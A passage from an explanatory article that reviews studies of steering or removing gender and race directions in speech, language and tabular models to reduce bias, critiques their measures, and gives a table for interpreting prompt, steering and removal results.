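| HuBERT, teens → forties | 17.87% → 98.48% | −0.440 |
| Whisper, men → women | 5.52% → 99.87% | −0.237 |
| Wav2Vec2, men → women | 8.09% → 99.87% | +0.118 |

In the Wav2Vec2 case, the next probe almost always gave the intended classification after the edit, while errors increased. Later layers nearly undid the change. At the final layer, the probe assigned 40.56% of the steered clips to women, compared with 39.67% without steering. The increase in errors is small enough to be chance, so the result is better evidence that the edit failed than that it did harm.

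Fading can't explain every small effect. In Whisper the shift lasted, with 96.53% of clips still on the "female" side at the final layer, but errors fell by only 0.237 points. That still closed almost a third of the gap between men and women, which was only 0.764 points to begin with. The larger reduction for Spanish speakers closed about 8% of an 8.662-point gap and came from just 36 clips.

There is also little reason to expect that closing the distance between two groups' activations would close the gap in errors. The groups differ in recording quality, speaking rate and, on Common Voice, the sentences they read, so the direction between their activations may accurately reflect differences between the speakers without containing the cause of the errors. Matched prompts for a language model avoid this problem.

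The 22 settings came from a search, and the researchers say they did not run a systematic set of placebo vectors. We therefore can't tell whether the small gains came from the speaker attributes or from selecting the best of many slight disturbances.

### When removing gender makes recommendations differ more

In the August 2026 study *Fair on the Surface?*, an edit that should have reduced a difference increased it. The researchers gave language models a user's history of films, books or games and asked for ten recommendations. Paired prompts differed only in a sentence such as "The user is a woman" or "The user is a man". The output gap is 0 if the two recommendation lists are identical and 1 if they share no items, and differences near the top of the lists count more. The internal gap measures how much the two prompts' activations differ in direction.

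They then removed the gender direction from five layers while two Qwen models read the prompts:

| Model and task | Internal gap, before → after | Output gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.00324 → 0.00194 | 0.381 → 0.588 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.00683 → 0.00092 | 0.400 → 0.499 |
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.00108 → 0.00014 | 0.359 → 0.764 |

The team measured only these steering results. Three more in the paper are estimates, and the claim that better prompts narrow the output gap appears to be based on an assumed reduction of about 5%.

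The researchers suggest that removing the gender direction destabilised how the models generate recommendations, and that this direction was not the only source of the difference. Another source would explain a gap that stayed the same, but not one that doubled, unless the removed direction, like the later units in Ahmad and colleagues' study, had been offsetting another influence.

If the removal destabilised the model, it should recommend items that suit the user less well, and its lists should diverge after any small change in wording, such as from "The user is an adult" to "The user is a grown-up". If the removal instead took away a counterweight to gender, the lists should differ in a consistent way, for example with more romances for women. The output gap can't distinguish these cases because it shows the size of a difference but not which way it goes. The researchers measure how well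 recommendations fit the user's history, but they don't report this for the edited models. They also didn't test the removal of a random direction for comparison.

The available evidence makes destabilisation the more likely explanation. The output gap rose most in Qwen3-32B, where the internal difference between the film prompts was much smaller than in Qwen2.5-7B, so the edit had less of a gender difference to remove. The edit also set the projection to zero, which may be far from its normal value for either gender. Clamping it to the midpoint between those two values would show whether this caused the problem. The fall in the internal gap isn't evidence for either explanation, because removing the difference between two groups' average activations almost certainly brings their activations closer together.

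*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) reports a similar reversal. Shan and Mueller switched off sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B that influenced how it matched occupations with races, genders or levels of education. This reduced racial and gender stereotypes without harming the model's ability to tell which group a name suggests. For education, switching off the most influential features increased the measured bias. They attribute this to "prior collapse", a term that suggests the model fell back on a default answer. Their measure compares the overall mix of answers with a reference, so a model that gave every occupation the same level of education would score as more biased, even if it had only lost information.

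### A race vector that worked on another task

A vector that also works on a second task is better evidence of a shared representation, but only if it works for the right reason. In November 2026, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran tested this in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, using TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data instead of text. One task was to predict urinary tract infections in young children. The other was to predict which Florida defendants in the COMPAS dataset would reoffend within two years.

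The researchers made counterfactual records in two ways. The simple version changed only the person's race. In the other, a language model also changed any features it predicted race would affect, and the researchers discarded records that conflicted with causal links estimated from the data. They measured bias as the average absolute difference between the predicted probabilities for the original and counterfactual records. The steering vector was the difference between the two sets of activations at layer 10, scaled to length 1.

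The table shows the changes at λ = 75, in percentage points.

| Source of the vector | Bias, infection | Bias, COMPAS | Accuracy, infection | Accuracy, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection data, only race changed | −15.4 | −8.9 | −5.5 | −4.3 |
| COMPAS, only race changed | −12.5 | +16.5 | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| Infection data, related features changed too | −2.1 | −1.8 | 0 | −2.0 |
| COMPAS, related features changed too | −8.8 | −4.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

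Bias fell in seven of the eight settings, including all four in which the vector came from the other task. The exception was a COMPAS vector applied to COMPAS, so it was not a failure of transfer. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the problem came from changing race without changing correlated features, such as the number of past offences. But the same vector reduced bias in the infection task. On COMPAS, bias also fell slightly until λ reached about 40 and then rose, which suggests that λ = 75 was too strong.

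The quality of the counterfactuals may still matter. Vectors from the simple records generally reduced bias more but lowered accuracy by up to 5.5 points, and the team suggests that unrealistic records add something other than race to the vector. Vectors from the more carefully made records had smaller effects and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. But these groups also differ in sample size and filtering, so a fair comparison would use the same people and test every vector on the same pairs.

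The bias measure can fall even if the model still treats race the same way. Anderson and colleagues recalculated the bias on the steered model, which suggests that both records in a pair received the same vector. Suppose the two records have scores of 0 and 0.6, giving probabilities of 50% and 65%. If steering adds 3 to both scores, the probabilities become 95% and 97%. The measured bias drops from 15 percentage points to 2, although the scores still differ by 0.6.

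In two infection settings, accuracy was exactly the same before and after steering. This is compatible with that explanation, since pushing confident predictions further from the threshold flips none of them. Switching off layer 10 reduced bias by only 1.6%, so it is also doubtful that race affects the prediction mainly through that layer. Measuring the change in the score gap and steering with random vectors of length 1 would help check this. Without those checks, successful transfer is weak evidence that the two tasks share a representation of race.

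Failed transfer can also have several causes. Intervening with Nguyen and Tan's race subspace made Gemma reject nearly everyone when the application was reformatted as a bulleted list. A researcher should first check whether the old direction still separates the groups in the new task. If not, a direction computed from the new task may work. If the groups are still separated, the intervention strength may be wrong, or later layers may use the signal differently. Shan and Mueller conclude that demographic bias comes from mechanisms specific to each task, which supports the last possibility.

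### Combining the three results

Changing the prompt, steering a representation and removing it test different things, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds that an effect shows that a component matters, but not what it does. In its example, zebra finches stop singing normally when researchers briefly silence one brain region, but recover after permanent damage to it. The sudden change disrupts other regions that produce the song.

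In the table, "yes" under steering means that steering at a strength real prompts can produce moved decisions as predicted, and moved them more than random vectors did. "Yes" under removal means that removing or clamping the signal narrowed the gap between prompts. If there was no gap, it means that the intervention changed decisions more than removing random directions did. An effect in the wrong direction counts as "no" and needs its own explanation.

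| Prompt change | Steering | Removal | What the combination supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The signal probably carries at least part of the prompt's effect. Related concepts, such as class, still need ruling out. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The model can use the signal, but the cue may also work through a second pathway or in non-linear form. Edit more layers and tokens together. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The decision depends on something in the removed part, but steering may have been too weak or in the wrong place. Check M and try a swap. |
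| Yes | No | No | The cue matters, but the researcher has probably not found the signal that carries it. Swap whole activations to locate it. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The model uses something along this direction, but perhaps not the attribute itself. Try other cues and check whether opposite effects cancel. |
| No | Yes | No | The model can respond to the signal, but there is no evidence that it normally does. Look for stronger or less obvious cues. |
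| No | No | Yes | The removal probably deleted other useful information or set an unnatural value. Clamp to the midpoint instead. |
| No | No | No | The signal probably has little effect on these decisions, provided that the sample was large and the same method detected a signal known to matter. |
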